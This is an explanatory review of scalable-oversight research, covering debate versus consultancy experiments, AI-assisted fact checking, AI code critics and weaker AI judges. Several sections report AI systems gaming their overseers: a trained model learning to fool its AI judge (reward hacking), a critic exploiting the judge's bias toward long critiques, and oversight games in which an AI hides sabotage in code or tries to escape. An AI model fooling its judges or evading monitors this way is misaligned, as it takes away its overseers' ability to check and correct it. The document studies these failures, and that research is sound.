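Most early debate experiments used the same collection of story questions as Wen's reading task. In 2022 Parrish and others showed people debates of one or two turns, which did not significantly improve their accuracy. In 2023 Michael and others had people debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Judges were right more often than when a single advocate argued for one answer, a setup called consultancy. In 2024 Khan and others found that debates between AIs about hidden stories also helped both human judges and weaker AI judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also from 2024, used only AI judges. When the judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

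When a judge can't see the text, a debater can help just by quoting it. Suppose the question is why a character left the city, and the story mentions on its ninth page that the police had arrested her brother. A debater who quotes that line has given the judge the answer. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of the advantage comes from debaters finding evidence rather than from judges checking arguments better.

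An overseer who has one afternoon to check ten thousand pages of records is in a similar position to a judge who can't see the story. The comparison doesn't hold for an overseer who has a whole proof but can't follow it, because quotations won't help.

The comparison with consultancy also favors debate, because in many of these experiments the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, with no opponent to object. According to Zhang and colleagues, many of the judges' errors in Michael's human consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

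### People judging unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues tested debate on people without hiding a text from them. They collected 507 human judgments in five experiments on ten scientific and technological subjects, including quantum computers and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant chose between two specific statements, read three rounds of argument and chose again, without looking anything up. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of each debate.

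One debate was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. One debater argued, correctly, that the United States had banned them, limiting an existing market. The other argued, incorrectly, that the country had paid for research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. The first debater cited Concorde, which was carrying passengers by 1976, and the second replied that nobody had built an aircraft that could fly reliably at such speeds.

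The main comparison between debate and consultancy involved 172 people. The numbers of people who changed their minds follow from the published percentages.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right afterwards | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58%, 68% | 57%, 73% |

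Consultancy changed many people's minds, about equally often in each direction, and left them more confident than debate did. One would expect this if people mostly followed the advocate, who argued for each side equally often.

Before the debate, the debate group answered 41.3% of the questions correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing, partly because of how the researchers chose participants and wrote the statements. They first asked about the subject in general, for example whether anyone had ever developed supersonic aircraft, and made sure that roughly half the participants held the false view. They then wrote each false statement to agree with that view. Participants with the correct general view initially got 61.7% of the specific questions right, and those with the false view got 20%. Chance probably contributed too, since participants across all the experiments averaged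 48.5% before reading anything.

The debates corrected some of these misconceptions. Accuracy rose from 20% to 44.4% among people who started with the false view, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among the others. This is good evidence that debate helped people who were wrong, because almost five times as many changed to the right answer as to the wrong one. The evidence that debate is better than consultancy is weaker, because the final scores for the two methods differ by 9 percentage points and the margin of error for groups this small is about 15 points.

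An accuracy of 57.6% is too low for a reliable check. With 92 people, the margin of error runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. An overseer who caught 57.6% of an AI's wrong answers and wrongly rejected 42.4% of its right ones would have a d′ of about 0.38, lower than that of the weak editor in the news website example. Their verdict would be useful only if the relative harm of the two errors fell within a narrow range. The top of that range is about 1.8 times the bottom, compared with 2.6 times for the editor.

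Keeping only the most confident verdicts improves accuracy. In a pool of people who had read debates, those who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the pool. An organization could accept their verdicts and send the other cases to an expert, if it has one.

The highest human score, 65.3%, comes from simulated voting in which more confident people's votes had more weight. The researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated what each group would have decided. Calculated the same way, accuracy before the debate was 45.8%. Simple majority voting after the debate reached 62.5%, so weighting votes by confidence got only two more groups right. When other participants discussed the debate in a chat room, their accuracy stayed at about 62%.

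These questions were hard only because people didn't know the facts. Outside the experiment, anyone could have settled the argument about Concorde with a quick search. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, without having experts check them.

### Help that human raters can use

An AI assistant can do the searching for the person. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models. An AI that could search the web correctly judged whether a sentence was accurate 87.7% of the time. Individual people, who were not trained fact checkers, were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority votes were right 80.6% of the time.

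People were still useful, because the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to when it was likely to be wrong. The researchers measured confidence by running the AI 50 times on each sentence and checking how often it gave the same verdict. In 280 cases, no more than 62% of the usable verdicts agreed. On these cases, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Handing only these cases to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

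The researchers then tried nine kinds of assistance on the difficult sentences. Showing raters the AI's search results and quotations from web pages, without its conclusions, raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's own verdict was right and did not measurably fall when the verdict was wrong.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, and raters reached 86%. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, so there was no overall gain. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also led people to rely on the AI too much, although the score was low for all of these sentences. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar result from Si and others, whose participants checked facts faster with an AI's explanations but also accepted its convincing mistakes.

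Jain's team also showed some raters two opposing arguments by the AI, much like a one-turn debate. These raters didn't rely too much on the assistance, but they were no more accurate than people without help. They had twice as much text to read as with any other kind of assistance, and may have ignored the arguments.

When several raters with search results and quotations voted on each difficult sentence, accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3%, up from 89.3%. Part of that increase may come from practice, because people who had taken part in earlier experiments could join this one. In a later round, experienced raters reached 82.7% working alone, and the quotations no longer helped them. Seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence on difficult sentences now made them less accurate than working alone. A company that uses such an assistant should therefore keep comparing its raters' accuracy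 with and without it.

### Critics that find flaws and invent them

Jain and colleagues summarize the results for CriticGPT, an AI critic of computer code that McAleese and others at OpenAI described in 2024. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. There was also a trade-off between thoroughness and accuracy, since a critic that reports more problems also tends to report more that don't exist.

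Invented flaws are especially troublesome when most work is sound, because most reported flaws can then be false alarms, as happens when fakes are rare. Believing every report will lead a reviewer to reject many good programs, but a reviewer who tires of false alarms may start to ignore real flaws.

A critic is much more useful if the reviewer can test what it reports. Anyone can check a claim that a program crashes on an empty list by running the program on one. A claim that the program's design will cause trouble as it grows is much harder to check, and a reviewer without expertise may have to trust the critic.

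Better AI may not make it easier for people to judge AI work. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Saunders and others that larger models were better at criticizing work but also produced work that was harder to criticize. Whether people benefit from better models depends on whether the models' skill at criticism grows faster than the difficulty of criticizing their work.

### Weaker AIs in place of people

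Human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a weaker AI to judge a stronger one. In experiments by Elasky's team on programming and logic, a critic reduced wrong approvals in three of five pairings. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing after the first critique. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, the judge checked the answer itself much less often once the critic had spoken.

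AI judges can differ greatly from people, though. Most of those Carro and colleagues tested started with far more knowledge of the science than the human participants had. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance. The effect of debate on one AI judge is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another, and probably a worse guide to its effect on people.

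AI judges do let researchers study what happens when debaters train to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model solved math problems and a weaker, fixed AI judged whether its answers were right. (RLAIF is training on ratings from an AI instead of people.) When the model trained alone, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, so it was learning to fool the judge. When it trained against a critic, its accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers brought accuracy to 77.3%.

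The critic could also learn to fool the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased toward length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but a limit that short can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in a similar way.

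In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well oversight works as the gap in ability grows. They had AIs of different strengths play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop or catch a "Houdini". They measured general ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher is expected to win about ten games out of eleven. The table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds across a 400-point gap, with a chain of intermediate overseers where this helps.

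| Game | The Guard's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The chances fall further when the gap is larger. Debate seems to do much better than the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would pick the right side half the time, so its lead may come mostly from the rules of the game. The estimates also depend on curves fitted to models from 2025 or earlier. The games don't capture real sabotage very well either, since Engels and colleagues note that people would often find the hidden code obvious. The figures are more useful for showing that success can vary widely between tasks at the same gap in ability than for forecasting how any particular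 system will do.

### Larger gaps, longer tasks and trained debaters

None of these experiments tested people overseeing an AI far more capable than they are on work that takes days. Carro's participants read a few hundred words about a single fact, Jain's raters judged one sentence at a time, and Wen's evaluators had ten minutes at most. A long task can contain errors that people can spot only if they remember an assumption from many pages earlier.

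Splitting the work into small pieces may not solve this. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

These studies also haven't tested people against debaters trained extensively to persuade human judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the statements it was given, but nobody had trained it on which arguments persuaded Carro's participants. Kenton's debaters trained to win, but their judge was an AI. The bias toward length that their critic exploited was easy to notice and limit. People's weaknesses may be harder to find, and a word limit won't remove all of them.

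Researchers could test this by combining the two designs. They would train a reward model on people's verdicts about debates, train debaters against it, and show the resulting debates to new human judges. Using questions with known answers, they could measure how often the judges approved wrong answers and rejected right ones as training continued. They would also need to give the debaters enough information to answer the questions, which Wen's reading experiment did not do.
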